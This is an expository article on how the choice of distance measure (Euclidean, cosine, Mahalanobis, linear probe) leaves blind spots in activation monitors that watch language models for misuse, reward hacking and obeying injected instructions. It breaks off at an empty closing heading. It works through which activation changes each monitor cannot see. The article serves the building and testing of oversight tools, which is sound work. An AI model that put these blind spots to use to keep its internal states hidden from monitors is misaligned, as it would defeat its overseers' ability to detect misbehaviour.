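# How the choice of distance measure creates blind spots in activation monitors

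## What an activation monitor measures

An activation monitor is a program that reads a neural network's internal numbers as it runs and raises an alarm when those numbers suggest harm or differ from those seen in normal use. Developers mainly use these monitors on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They may want to detect a user asking for help with a cyberattack, or an agent starting to cheat on its task. To tell one case from another, the monitor needs a measure of difference, and any measure responds strongly to some differences and hardly at all to others.

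### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every token position, and these new vectors are the activations. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses Beam, a Reflection AI model whose activations hold 5,120 numbers each. Each activation is therefore a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, with a length, a direction and a distance from other points. Activations carry rich information about the model's computations, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can't understand them by reading the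 raw numbers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer a layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it, and this running vector is the residual stream. One step of the process is

h_l = h_(l-1) + F(Norm(h_(l-1)))

where h_(l-1) is the stream at one token position before step l, h_l is the stream after it, and F is whatever the step computes. A standard layer contains two such steps. The first is attention, for which F also takes in the vectors at earlier tokens. The second is a small network, the MLP, that works on each position separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe the MLP's contribution at the finest grain: each of its neurons adds one fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires.

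Norm rescales a vector. Beam uses RMSNorm, a common version that divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Doubling the input leaves the output unchanged. The rescaling applies only to the copy that F receives, and F's output is added to the unscaled stream. Vectors in the stream can therefore differ a good deal in length, but almost none of that difference reaches F. Length still has an effect, because an addition of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. A monitor that reads the raw stream has access to length, which the next layer mostly discards, so its builder has to decide how to handle it.

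Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an ideal reader of a model's complete input could do at least as well as any reader of its activations, because once the model is fixed, its activations are a function of that input. Reading activations is still useful in practice because the model has already turned the text into vectors, and a small program can reuse that work at every token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second, comparably capable language model check every conversation could double the cost of running the service.

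### The steps of building one

The builder first chooses which layers and which token positions to read. Khatri (2026) describes Undercurrent, an open-source library whose configuration file lists these choices and the detector that receives the vectors. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind take one vector per token from a single layer in the middle of the model. Alfano and colleagues tried three depths in Beam and built their main monitor on the vectors entering block 26. The choice of layer matters because the stream changes with every addition, and a distinction that is easy to read at one depth may be faint at another.

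A conversation yields one vector per token, sometimes a million of them, and pooling combines these into the single number that the alarm needs. The simplest method is to take the mean, which dilutes short signals. If ten tokens score 8 and the other 9,990 tokens of a prompt score 0, the average is 0.008. Kramár and colleagues' mean-pooled detector missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Taking the single highest-scoring token avoids the dilution, but every additional token then adds another chance of a false alarm, and one detector of this type flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Moving averages, attention pooling (in which the detector learns how much weight to give each token) and rolling windows fall between these extremes. The version Kramár and colleagues selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and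 flagged about 1% of the harmless long prompts.

The order of pooling and scoring can matter too. With a linear score, averaging the vectors and then scoring gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging. This is not true of a distance, because two tokens may lie far from the centre of normal use on opposite sides and still have an average at the centre.

The builder fits the detector on a reference set of normal or safe examples, which determines what counts as "normal". Harmless requests that look like attacks need particular attention. Kramár and colleagues collected these separately as "hard negatives", such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. If the reference set contained only recipes and holiday plans, that request would look highly unusual to the detector.

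The builder then fits a score, a rule that turns activations into a number that is higher for more suspicious inputs, and picks a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of errors on validation data, which they use for neither fitting nor the final test. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has weight 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a hard negative 2. These weights reflect a judgement that attacks are rare and that bothering ordinary users is harmful. Alfano and colleagues instead set the threshold to flag a fixed share of harmless validation conversations, 1% or 5%, and accept whatever detection rate results.

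Finally, a monitor needs a response to an alarm. Khatri's library can stop a request before the model produces its next token, or it can run the detector alongside the model without delaying the response. An alarm can also trigger a further check instead of a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first stage that uses little computation screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Because a false alarm at the first stage only adds some computation, that stage can flag more exchanges. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for a similar purpose. The detector's score decides the clear cases at either end, and a language model classifies those in between.

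### Unlike normal use, or like known harm

An activation monitor's score can measure either how much a request differs from normal use or how much it resembles known harm. The first is anomaly detection, which requires only safe data to build. The second is classification, which requires labeled examples of both harmful and harmless requests. The two measurements can give different results for the same request. A harmless request in an obscure dialect may be unlike anything in the reference set, while a request for malware may look much like thousands of ordinary programming questions.

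*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) was an early application of the first question to a language model assistant. Bai and colleagues took activations from prompts in which people sought ordinary help, with no harmful prompts included, and computed their mean and covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. They then scored each new prompt by its distance from that mean, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the helpful prompts varied little. In the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, the middle layers worked best, reaching an AUROC of about 0.85, which means that a random harmful prompt scored above a random helpful one about 85% of the time.

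Bai and colleagues valued the method because it doesn't depend on whichever harmful examples are available, but they acknowledged that it performed clearly worse on this task than methods that use such examples. When they gave the detector just ten harmful prompts, its AUROC on the largest model rose to 0.94. With ten harmful prompts, the detector reached 0.86 on a model with 13 million parameters, about the same as it achieved without them on a model four thousand times the size.

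Suitable labels can be scarce, though. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write that monitoring for rare misbehaviour usually involves many examples of good behaviour and only a handful of bad. There are no labelled examples for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of yet.

The monitors that AI companies described in 2026 mostly address the second question. Google DeepMind has deployed activation classifiers in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Alfano and colleagues built theirs to detect the same kind of misuse in long sessions with coding agents. Other classifiers monitor the model's own conduct. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports detectors for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. OpenAI's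 *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring in which activation probes form "Layer 0", below a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

In anomaly detection the role of distance is plain, since the score is a distance from normal use. In classification it takes a little algebra to find. Suppose the builder averages the harmful activations to get a centre m_h, averages the safe ones to get m_s, and flags a new activation x when it lies nearer to m_h. Subtracting one squared straight-line distance from the other gives

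|x − m_s|² − |x − m_h|² = 2(m_h − m_s)·x + constant

Subtracting the squared distances from x to the two centres cancels the |x|² terms, so the difference depends only on the projection of x onto the line joining the centres. A monitor that uses this difference is a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by its projection onto one learned direction. Other ways of training a probe give a different direction w, but the score w·x + b, divided by the length of w, is still the distance from x to the boundary between "harmful" and "safe", with the sign showing which side x is on. Two activations that differ only in directions perpendicular to w get the same score, however far apart they are.

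### Counting the errors

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful ones it flags. If a monitor with a 1% false positive rate and 70% recall checks 100,000 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, it raises 1,000 false alarms and 70 correct ones, so about one alarm in fifteen is correct.

Both rates depend on the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, so researchers like it for comparing detectors. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But AUROC averages over all pairs, while an operator cares about the few harmless examples with the highest scores. If every harmful conversation outscores 98 of 100 harmless ones but falls below the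 other two, the AUROC is 0.98. Yet a threshold that allows only one false alarm must be higher than every harmful conversation's score, so recall is zero.

This happens in real monitors to varying degrees. On a test of isolated cybersecurity requests, the detector that Alfano and colleagues built had an AUROC of 0.962. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, it caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. Gao tested whether a monitor could predict when an agent would obey instructions planted in the text its tools returned. The AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold chosen to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. The AUROC did not reveal this failure. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and labels the result as resting on too little data, so it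 is poor evidence of how often monitors of this kind fail.

A monitor's false positive rate also depends on whether one counts by check or by task. An agent may trigger dozens of checks in one task, and a false alarm at any of them interrupts the work. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

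Some misses happen because the threshold is too high. The harmful case scored fairly high, and a lower threshold would have caught it but caused more false alarms. Other misses come from a blind spot, which is a kind of change in the activations that distinguishes a harmful case from a harmless one but barely moves the monitor's score. If s is the score, x the activation in the harmless case and d the change, then s(x + d) is almost equal to s(x). Moving the threshold doesn't help much here, because the harmful cases score almost the same as the harmless ones they started from. Mean pooling has a blind spot for short passages in long prompts, and a linear probe has one for every direction at right angles to its own. A monitor can have a high AUROC despite a blind spot if the test set contains no changes of that kind.

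## What each distance ignores

When a monitor's score is a short formula, its builder can use algebra to find the blind spots before collecting any data. Cosine distance, Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance and linear probe scores are all short formulas, and each determines which changes to an activation leave the score unchanged.

A made-up model with only three coordinates makes the four distances easier to compare. In normal use, its activations average m = (100, 0, 0), and the coordinates vary independently, each along a bell curve, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The first coordinate is much larger than the others, as a few "rogue" coordinates can be in real language models. The monitor then receives four new activations: A = (125, 0, 0), B = (100, 0, 1), C = (200, 0, 0) and D = (100, 5, 0).

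### Length and angle

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between an activation x and a reference point, here the mean m:

d_E = |x − m| = √((x_1 − m_1)² + (x_2 − m_2)² + ...)

Shifting or rotating the whole space leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025), which presents a tool for visualising activations, gives the short proof for rotations. Doubling every coordinate doubles every distance, which is harmless as long as the builder doubles the threshold too. But stretching only one coordinate changes which activations count as far away. Using Euclidean distance therefore assumes that all coordinates share one scale. In the three-coordinate model they don't, since a deviation of 5 is half a standard deviation in the first coordinate and fifty standard deviations in the third.

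Cosine distance depends only on the angle θ between the two vectors:

d_C = 1 − cos θ = 1 − (x·m) / (|x||m|)

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the distance, so any information carried by length is lost. According to *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024), people usually choose this measure because they think the direction of a learned vector matters more than its length.

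Cosine distance measures angles from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, so using it also assumes that the origin is meaningful. B and D are only 2.9 degrees apart. If the builder first subtracts the mean from both, they become (0, 0, 1) and (0, 5, 0), which are at right angles, and their cosine distance rises from 0.0013 to 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a cosine computed after this centring no longer depends on where the origin was. But centring turns the mean into the zero vector, which has no direction, so the monitor must compare new activations with something else, such as individual reference examples.

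Euclidean distance combines length and angle, and a little algebra separates them:

|x − m|² = (|x| − |m|)² + 2|x||m|(1 − cos θ)

The first term depends only on the two lengths, and the second grows with cosine distance. If both vectors have length one, the first term is zero and squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cos θ). The two measures then rank activations in the same order, so switching between them can't uncover anything new.

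In high-dimensional spaces, cosines bunch into a narrow range, as Euclidean distances tend to do. In 5,120 dimensions, the size of the Beam activations described earlier, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. This weakens a common argument for cosine, which Athreya and Rosen make their default partly because Euclidean distances bunch. The better reason to use cosine is a belief that length is noise in the model being monitored.

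That belief can be hard to settle, as a case from a language model shows. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Before that training, they measured how far each test prompt's activation lay from the average activation of the training prompts. Prompts that were closer by cosine distance generally drew more harmful answers from the trained model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (The figure describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best layer for each model, so single prompts would be less predictable.)

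For Google's Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance gave a correlation of the opposite sign. At the layer in question, the activations had an average length of about 62,000 and their lengths varied widely, while their cosines all lay between 0.95 and 0.99. Euclidean distance therefore mostly reflected length, and the two had a correlation of 0.99 across the groups of prompts.

Cosine distance was probably the better choice for the question that Li and colleagues asked, but it ignores the length of the activations. Length had a correlation of 0.75 with how harmful the answers were, and a monitor could use that signal. Length also doesn't always affect Euclidean distance in the same direction. When the training data was bad medical advice, longer activations in Gemma 3 were mostly closer to the training average, with a correlation of −0.89 between length and distance. The formula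 allows for this, since lengthening an activation can bring it closer to an average that is longer still.

The angle between two learned vectors can also be an accident of training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* shows that some learned vectors can be rescaled in ways that don't change their dot products but can make their cosines almost anything. Suppose a system matches films to viewers by the dot product of their vectors. Doubling the first coordinate of every film and halving the first coordinate of every viewer changes no match. But two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) move to (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine goes from 0 to 0.6.

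Yao and colleagues describe the same freedom inside a transformer's attention heads. A head computes query and key vectors, whose dot products determine how much one token draws on another. In ordinary dot-product attention, one can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and make a compensating change to the keys while keeping the model's output the same. This can alter the distances and angles between keys. It doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is a reason for caution with monitors that read queries or keys, but not with those that read the stream.

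### Dividing by the normal spread

Mahalanobis distance deals with unequal scales by using the covariance matrix Σ of the reference set:

d_M = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

The formula is easier to read in the form that Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use. They take the principal components of the reference set, which are perpendicular directions along which its variations are uncorrelated. If y_i is how far x lies from the mean along direction i, and λ_i is the variance of the reference set along it, then

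d_M² = y_1²/λ_1 + y_2²/λ_2 + ...

Each term is the square of a number of standard deviations. In the three-coordinate model, the directions are the coordinates, so B, which is 1 unit out along a coordinate whose standard deviation is 0.1, scores 10.

Another way to get the same number is to whiten the activations, which means rescaling them so that every direction has variance one, and then to use Euclidean distance. Whitening multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), the matrix that gives Σ⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. The squared Euclidean distance between the whitened points is

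|Σ^(−1/2)x − Σ^(−1/2)m|² = (x − m)ᵀ Σ^(−1/2) Σ^(−1/2) (x − m) = d_M²

In the example, whitening divides the coordinates by 10, 1 and 0.1. This moves the mean to (10, 0, 0) and B to (10, 0, 10), so they are now 10 apart.

Mahalanobis distance uses the spread of the data as its units, so it can stay the same under changes that alter both other distances. Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A changes the covariance from Σ to AΣAᵀ. When the builder refits the detector, the matrices cancel and every score stays the same. The stretched films and the rewritten attention heads are both examples of this. But once fitted, the detector gives the same score to all activations on the surface of any one ellipsoid around the mean. The ellipsoid is long in directions where activations vary a lot during normal use, so a large movement in those directions adds little to the score.

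Scoring activations by their Mahalanobis distance to the mean assumes that normal activations form one ellipsoid. Suppose half of a service's traffic is about programming and half is about recipes, and the activations form two separate clusters with the mean in the empty space between them. An activation at the mean would resemble nothing in the reference set, but it would score 0, the lowest possible score. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a similar example, a point on a sphere that differs from every reference point but is not unusual by its distance to the mean. Its remedy amounts, under suitable conditions, to measuring the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest reference example.

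Even a single cluster can depart from the bell-curve shape that Mahalanobis distance assumes. High-dimensional activations that follow a bell curve in every direction tend to have nearly equal lengths. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that activation lengths in several image classifiers varied far more than this. In one of them, the detector scored images with short activations as normal whether or not they resembled the training images. Pictures of a single flat colour tend to produce short activations, which helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors often fail on them.

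Dividing by the variance also assumes that deviations matter most where normal use hardly varies. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this in an image classifier with 512 principal components. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the detector had to recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. The nine components with the most variance, which held about 70% of it, gave an AUROC of 0.881. The other 503 gave 0.941, slightly better than the 0.939 from all 512. The top nine were far more useful for sorting the photographs into classes. A classifier using only those nine reached 94.1% accuracy, while one using the rest reached 20.5%. The low-variance components held most of the signal for spotting unfamiliar images, but the same may not hold for harmful requests to a language model, which may be quite familiar in form.

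Low-variance directions are also the hardest to measure, because the distance divides by the variance, and a small error in a small variance becomes a large error in the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026), which describes a method for attaching uncertainty estimates to a language model's predictions, offers an optional fix, which is to keep only the principal components that together explain at least 95% of the variance. In the three-coordinate model, the first coordinate holds 99% of the variance, so this fix would delete the other two and make B and D identical to the mean.

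Having many dimensions can also make the monitor miss a large deviation in one direction. For normal activations each term in the sum averages 1, so with 5,120 coordinates the squared distance averages 5,120. If the whitened coordinates are independent and Gaussian, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 101. An activation that is ten standard deviations out in one direction and ordinary in all the others adds only about 100 to the sum. With a threshold that flags 5% of normal activations, the monitor would catch about a quarter of such cases. A probe that read only that direction would catch practically all of them.

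### One learned direction

The score of a linear probe is

s = w·x + b

where b is a constant. As the previous section showed, moving x at right angles to the learned direction w leaves the score unchanged. Rescaling or shifting the activations does no damage if the builder adjusts w and b to match. The assumption is that one direction holds the signal.

Some information can't be represented in one direction. Yao and colleagues cite language models that represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A probe reads the position along a single line through that circle, and two days on opposite sides of the line can have the same position, so telling every day apart takes two directions.

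A probe's score also has a sign, unlike a distance. If the probe reads the second coordinate of the three-coordinate model, D scores 5 and its mirror image (100, −5, 0) scores −5. A monitor that flags only high scores would treat the mirror image as exceptionally safe, although it is just as far from normal use as D.

The choice of measure matters for comparing probes as well. Take one probe with direction (0, 1, 0) and another with direction (0, 1, 1). Their cosine is 0.71, which suggests that they differ a good deal. But the third coordinate varies so little in normal use that their scores have a correlation of 0.995. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, propose weighting the cosine of two probes u and v by the covariance of the data:

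uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, but this measure multiplies by it, because a probe's weight on a coordinate that never varies doesn't affect how the probe ranks the data.

Ying and colleagues compared probes in three language models with probes trained directly on a new task, and checked how well the similarity between them predicted a probe's AUROC on that task. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC in every condition, compared with between 6% and 72% for the plain cosine. Their method needs labelled data from the new task. With a covariance from normal use alone, the weighted cosine would rate the two probes above as nearly identical, even if the harm they were meant to catch appeared as a large change in the third coordinate.

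### Four activations, four measures

The table gives the four activations' scores against the mean. The probe uses only the second coordinate. The last row gives the threshold at which each measure would flag 5% of normal activations.

| Activation | Euclidean | Cosine | Mahalanobis | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (125, 0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B = (100, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.00005 | 10 | 0 |
| C = (200, 0, 0) | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
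| D = (100, 5, 0) | 5 | 0.00125 | 5 | 5 |
| 5% threshold | 19.6 | 0.0002 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

If A is the harmful one, only Euclidean distance catches it. A has the same direction and second coordinate as the mean, so no threshold would let cosine distance or the probe catch it. Mahalanobis distance narrowly misses it. About 10% of normal activations score above 2.5, so a builder who accepted twice as many false alarms would catch A.

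If B is harmful, only Mahalanobis distance detects it. More than 95% of normal activations are further from the mean than B in Euclidean distance, and about a third are at a larger angle to the mean. The probe gives B the same score as the mean.

C is a larger version of A, and Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance both flag it. Cosine distance and the probe give it a score of zero, and would still do so even if its first coordinate were a million.

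Every distance measure except Euclidean distance detects D. D is 5 from the mean in the second coordinate, which is five standard deviations, but the first coordinate is so noisy that more than 60% of normal activations are further from the mean than D is.

Mahalanobis distance misses only one of the four cases, but the count depends on the choice of test cases. With several more like A, Euclidean distance would miss fewer cases than Mahalanobis distance. With thousands of coordinates instead of three, Mahalanobis distance would miss most cases like B, for the reason given above. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any of the four measures crosses its threshold would catch all four cases, but it could flag up to 20% of normal activations instead of 5%.

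Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) note in *GradPCA*, a study of image classifiers, that no detector of unusual inputs is best against every possible source of them. They therefore narrow the question to whether an input falls outside the region that normal inputs can occupy. A monitor for harm can't always do this, because a harmful request may produce an activation well inside the normal region. Until builders know where harm shows in the activations, they have no grounds for calling any of these measures the best.

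## Checking for dominant directions and coordinates

In the three-coordinate model, one coordinate was much larger than the others, which largely determined what cosine and Euclidean distance could detect. Language models often have coordinates like that. Before choosing a measure, a builder should check how much of the score comes from a few coordinates or from an average shared by all the activations. This check requires only a sample of ordinary activations, with no harmful examples.

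### The average cosine of random pairs

If activations pointed in every direction equally often, the cosines of random pairs would average zero. In most language models they average well above zero, which is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the mean cosine between words picked at random from different sentences, in each layer of the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 the mean was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12, the last, so random words in that layer pointed in nearly the same direction.

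A cosine can only be interpreted by comparing it with this baseline. Suppose the activations for one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If random pairs average 0, the sentence has hardly affected the word's activation. But if random pairs average 0.99, as Ethayarajh points out, the activations for the same word are less alike than those for two random words. Because the baseline can differ between layers, a cosine threshold that works at one layer may be useless at the next.

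Ethayarajh interpreted the high average cosine similarity between activations to mean that they occupy a narrow cone. But the average can be high either because every coordinate contributes a little or because one coordinate contributes nearly everything.

### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, separated these cases by writing the cosine as a sum with one term for each coordinate:

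cos(u, v) = u_1v_1/(|u||v|) + u_2v_2/(|u||v|) + ...

Averaging each coordinate's term in the cosine over many random pairs shows how much that coordinate contributes to the anisotropy. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all transformers with 12 layers and 768 coordinates, and sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied 99.6% of the average cosine, compared with about 0.13% if all coordinates contributed equally. Such "rogue dimensions" have averages far from zero. The top one in XLNet's last layer averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

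A coordinate that is large but constant raises all the cosines without necessarily changing their order, so a monitor with a suitable threshold could still work. A large coordinate that also varies a lot is a worse problem, because it determines which pairs count as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the top coordinates, recomputing the cosines for the same pairs and correlating the new values with the old. The squared correlation, r², is near 1 if the pairs compare in much the same way without the removed coordinates, and near 0 if those coordinates almost entirely determined the original cosines.

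| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

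Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, does not have this problem. The average cosine alone can miss a dominant coordinate. BERT's layer 11 is the least anisotropic of the transformer layers in the table, yet one of its 768 coordinates determined almost all the variation in its cosines. In GPT-2, the top coordinate contributed three quarters of the average cosine, but removing it alone had fairly little effect. Removing three coordinates had a large effect.

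Euclidean distance suffered too. Removing the three coordinates with the most variance from layer 9 of GPT-2 left an r² of 0.002. In BERT the effect was smaller and less consistent, with an r² of 0.434 in layer 11 and 0.990 in layer 12 after removing one coordinate. (The paper's Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet repeat its cosine figures digit for digit, probably by mistake, so they are not usable as evidence.)

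A coordinate can dominate cosine without having much effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. Zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine made almost no difference in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch between influence on cosine and influence on predictions was milder in BERT. The rogue coordinates tracked full stops and the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had a mean cosine above 0.99, against 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere. A cosine monitor reading those layers might be detecting mostly position and punctuation.

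### Newer models

The four transformers date from 2018 and 2019 and are much smaller than current models. Newer models also have dominant coordinates, though to varying degrees. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) lists 10 rogue dimensions among the 3,072 coordinates of Llama-3.2-3B and 53 among the 5,120 of Qwen-3-14B.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when dominant coordinates matter. The study compared cosine with 18 other measures on sentence vectors from 19 models with up to seven billion parameters, scoring each measure on how well it matched labelled similarities between sentences. In ten of the models, no coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation. In the other nine, a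 measure based on ranks beat cosine by 0.053 on average, a useful gain given that cosine reached only 0.324 on those models. Qwen2.5-7B was one of the models where the alternatives helped.

The share of variance in the top coordinate predicted the size of the gain with a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for the mean cosine of random pairs. Excluding GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate, only lowers the 0.95 to 0.91. The variance share is therefore probably the better choice for a builder who computes just one number. Most of the models with evenly spread variance had been trained in ways designed to make their cosines meaningful. Chat models usually haven't, so a monitor's builder should expect them to be more like the other nine models.

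Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found that anisotropy fell as size increased across twelve models of one to eight billion parameters. It was 0.997 in the smallest, the base version of Gemma-3 1B. Jeong treats cosine-based comparisons as unreliable when anisotropy is above 0.95, and found that linearly rescaling the similarities afterwards didn't help. Rescaling doesn't help a monitor either. Stretching scores from between 0.95 and 0.99 to between 0 and 1 makes them easier to read, but it doesn't change their order and therefore doesn't change the AUROC.

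The result can also depend on which of a model's vectors the monitor reads. Mamba is a type of language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.9999 between the final states for ten sentences on subjects as different as cats and quantum mechanics. When the same model's token outputs were averaged for each sentence, the mean cosine between those averages was 0.453.

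### Massive activations

Some extreme values appear at only a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, loosely defined these "massive activations" as single values whose size is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median size in their layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. They occurred in two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Some other models also have them at commas and at words such as "and" and "of".

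Checking each coordinate's average can miss massive activations, so the builder also needs to look at individual tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B that were large across many tokens, and none of these held the massive activations.

These extreme values are hard to avoid in the middle layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early steps add the values to the residual stream, and one or a few late steps subtract them. At least 98% of each model's vocabulary produced them when placed first in the text, so the position matters far more than the word. While the values are present, the affected tokens have cosines close to 1 with each other, even if their activations differed before the values were added.

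These tokens are usually also attention sinks, meaning they receive a large share of later tokens' attention regardless of their content. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this moves it towards a trigger direction. The MLP multiplies two projections of its input, so its output along certain coordinates grows with the square of the input. A token that lines up with the trigger direction therefore gets very large values in those coordinates.

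Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. The account assumes that a nonlinear function inside the MLP passes the affected values through almost unchanged, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They attribute the effect to a single coordinate of the MLP's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, for example, coordinate 894 had a value of 8.8 at the first token, while all the others were below 2 in size. When they fed random vectors into that MLP, it produced massive activations if the largest value was in coordinate 894, but not if they moved that value to either of two other coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise places the onset of massive activations in one layer, after which the direction of the affected activations stays stable.

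Normalisation removes most of the effect that such extreme values have on the next layer, so it is not obvious why training produces them. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) offers an explanation based on gradients, the signals that training sends backwards through the model to adjust its weights. Gradients follow the attention pattern in reverse, so a token that many later tokens attend to collects gradients from all of them. Normalisation shrinks the gradients that pass back through it roughly in proportion to the length of the activation, so a huge activation shields the token from large gradients. When Chen and colleagues weakened these gradients in another way, the attention sinks remained but the massive activations largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the extreme values are a by-product of training and have little to do with the content of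 the text.

The affected coordinates have to be found separately for each model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random seeds and found no overlap in their top three coordinates. But the top three stayed the same across ten unrelated passages of text, so a small sample is enough to find them. Some designs mostly avoid the problem. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation at the output of each step, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 520 and the model predicted text slightly better.

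Massive activations distort a monitor's measurements most when it averages over tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, a first token with a value of 2,622 adds 26 to the average of a 100-token prompt, but only 0.66 to that of a 4,000-token prompt. Suppose each of the other 4,095 coordinates has an average of magnitude about 0.1, and two unrelated prompts are at right angles in those coordinates. Their cosine similarity is 0.94 if both have 100 tokens and 0.01 if both have 4,000. Euclidean distance is also sensitive to length. The two unrelated prompts are about 9 apart if they have the same length, while a 100-token and a 4,000-token prompt with identical content are more than 25 apart. A monitor using either measure would largely be detecting prompt length. Scoring each token by its Euclidean distance and keeping the highest score is no better, because the highest score would nearly always come from the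 first token.

### Remedies and their costs

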